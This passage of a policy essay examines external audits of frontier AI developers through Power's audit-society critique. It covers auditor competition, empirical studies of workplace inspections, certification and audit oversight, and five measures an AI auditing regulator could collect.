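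Each fault needs its own remedy. Clear wording can correct unreasonable expectations, at least among people who read past the headline. Closing the gap over incident reports requires legislation, and poor work will come to light only if auditors' files are inspected. Auditors tend to favour explaining audits to the public, which is the cheapest remedy for them.

### What Power's critique predicts for AI developers

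If Power is right, several things should happen at frontier developers after 2028, and an auditor or a journalist could check each of them.

- Safety staff will move from research to documentation. Suppose a team of 40 researchers spends 5 percent of its time on records for outsiders in 2027. At 25 percent in 2030, the company would have lost the equivalent of eight full-time researchers.
- A compliance office, probably reporting to the general counsel, will handle nearly all contact with the auditor. This would be a sign of decoupling, particularly if the auditor's interview list contains the same ten well-prepared people every year.
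- Developers will trim their frameworks to what somebody can tick. They will keep promises to hold meetings and publish reports and drop promises about results.
- Researchers will prefer tests that give a clean score to open-ended attempts to find out what a model might do. An investigation with no pass mark is hard to audit, but it may be the one that finds an unexpected danger.

AI makes decoupling much cheaper. A hospital that wanted to fake a review procedure had to pay people to write up reviews. A developer's agents could produce a detailed, well-argued approval memo for every decision at almost no cost, even if none of the people named in it had read it. One sign of this would be that memos get longer while the officers who approve them keep them open for less time.

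Power predicted that failures would lead to more auditing, and this has arguably happened already. Within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, six companies had promised outside audits, though nobody had yet shown that an audit would have prevented the break-in.

Some of the extra paperwork would be worth having, provided people inside the company use it. A company that can't say which version of a model its engineers tested, for example, needs better records whether or not an auditor asks for them. To check whether the records are used, an auditor could ask for three decisions in the past year that turned out differently because of a document the framework requires, and should worry if nobody can name one.

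### Competition among auditors

Scholl objects that if developers can choose among licensed verifiers, the verifiers will do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. He argues that credit-rating agencies were rational to be lenient before 2008, because penalties would take about a decade to arrive and would never threaten an agency's survival, while refusing a generous rating lost business at once.

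Fathom, which promotes the licensing model, welcomed the FRONTIER Act with the argument Scholl attacks, that competing verifiers will improve their methods if the government can revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field." Licensed rating agencies faced no comparable rule tying their licences to results, so the comparison with 2008 is less exact than Scholl suggests.

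The disagreement is over whether anyone can recognise bad audits in time. Unpaid loans exposed bad mortgage ratings within a few years, but a bad AI assessment may never be exposed without a catastrophe. Holding auditors accountable for what Fathom calls "real-world outcomes" therefore means little unless the government repeats some of the audits.

A weighted lottery could assign verifiers at random and still keep some of the competition that Scholl expects random assignment to destroy. Each licensed team would get more tickets if repeat audits had confirmed its past work, and developers' opinions would not affect its chances. Teams would therefore win more business by finding problems that a second team also finds.

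### What inspections, certificates and control audits have achieved

Researchers have measured the effects of several kinds of checking, and the results suggest when Power is right.

The best evidence on workplace inspections comes from a 2012 study in *Science* by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson. It compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injuries by 26 percent more, with no detectable loss of jobs. Because the agency chose the workplaces at random, the inspections probably caused the difference.

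Workplace inspections seem to reduce injuries much more when they lead to penalties. In a 2012 study of Pennsylvania manufacturers, Amelia Haviland and colleagues found that inspections that led to a fine cut injuries by 19 to 24 percent a year over the next two years. They found no such effect for inspections without a fine, or at workplaces with more than 250 employees. These results suggest that audits in Illinois may have little effect, because the auditor can't fine anybody and most clients will be large. The effect of penalties may also weaken over time. Wayne Gray and John Mendeloff found in 2005 that inspections with penalties had reduced serious injuries by about 19 percent in the early 1980s but by only about 1 percent in the 1990s.

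Publicity can partly replace fines. The federal workplace safety agency used to issue a press release only when a penalty exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. In a 2020 paper, Matthew Johnson compared the effects of penalties just above and just below that cutoff. He estimated that a single press release improved compliance at other nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have. Frontier developers watch each other closely, so a published finding against one could have a similar effect on the others. But there are only a handful of them, and they may decide it is safest to promise less.

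Certificates have a weaker record. In 2010 Levine and Toffel compared Californian companies certified under ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar uncertified companies, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The certified companies grew faster and were more likely to report no injuries, but the cost of their injuries did not change. Some of the difference may come from the kind of company that seeks a certificate. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety and environmental programme, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. The programme, which is the closest of these cases to a voluntary safety framework, had no penalties at that time and did not require outside checks.

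In 2010 Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined companies that had promised the US Environmental Protection Agency that they would audit their own compliance. The companies were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors.

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 what it had cost to exempt small American companies from having an auditor attest to their internal controls. Between 2007 and 2014 the exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees. But about 9 percent of them seemed to have bad controls that they had not reported, and failing to fix these lowered those companies' combined later profits by about $719 million. The estimate depends on a statistical model of which companies had bad controls. It is more favourable to attestation than the GAO's comparison of how often companies correct their accounts, which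 showed almost no benefit.

There is also evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. Some countries used to keep PCAOB inspectors out, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. In 2016 he reported that the inspectable auditors warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses, and that their clients manipulated earnings less. These are signs of stricter auditing, and most studies of auditing measure quality no more directly than this.

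Power's predictions seem to hold best where no outsider checks and failures have no consequences, as in the early years of Responsible Care. Checks by someone who can penalize failures have produced modest improvements. The Illinois audit has an outside examiner and publication but only small fines, so a sensible guess is that it will do some good at companies that care about their reputation for safety and little at others.

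### What a regulator should measure

A regulator would learn almost nothing from the number of audits or the share of clean opinions, because both would look excellent even if audits were completely decoupled from developers' practices. The PCAOB's deficiency rate is a better measure, but its fall in 2025 has at least three possible explanations: better audits, easier selections and more lenient inspectors. A regulator of AI auditors could rule out the last two by picking some files at random every year, always examining them in the same way, and publishing how many proposed findings its board removed.

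Measuring auditors is a sensitive subject. In November 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) adopted rules that would have made audit firms report statistics about themselves and their individual audits, but it withdrew them less than three months later, according to its *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*. AI legislators would do better to put such a requirement in the statute than leave it to a regulator. Five measures would be worth collecting.

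1. **Breaches that the auditor missed.** Suppose the first team finds eight breaches and a second team, working separately, finds six, four of them the same. The first team caught four of the second team's six, or two thirds, so its eight breaches imply about 12 in total. The teams found ten between them, so about two are probably still unknown. If both teams looked in the same places, the true number is higher.
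2. **Breaches that surface later.** Illinois's emergency management agency will receive both incident reports and audit reports. Its staff could list every incident that happened in a year with a clean opinion and ask the auditor to explain each one.
3. **Repairs.** The regulator should record how many weeks a developer takes to fix a finding and how often the same finding returns.
4. **Decisions that changed.** This means the share of releases that a safety review delayed, restricted or stopped. A share of zero over several years would suggest that the reviews are for show, though a careful company might also have few problems to catch.
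5. **Costs to safety work.** An anonymous yearly survey could ask safety staff how many hours they spend on records for auditors and whether they have dropped any work because it was hard to document.

Measurement should start in 2027, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline after the audits begin. Even with a baseline, a before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, since the models will change at the same time. There will also be almost no unaudited large developers to use as a comparison, because the Illinois act covers nearly all of them.

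A regulator could get around this by experimenting within each company. Suppose five developers have 40 controls each, and a lottery picks half of the 200 for extra unannounced tests. If 20 percent of the untested controls failed the following year and only 10 percent of the tested ones did, the 10-point difference would be about twice its standard error. That is just enough to suggest that the tests changed behaviour, but controls in the same company tend to fail together, which weakens the result, so the experiment would need a second or third year to be convincing.
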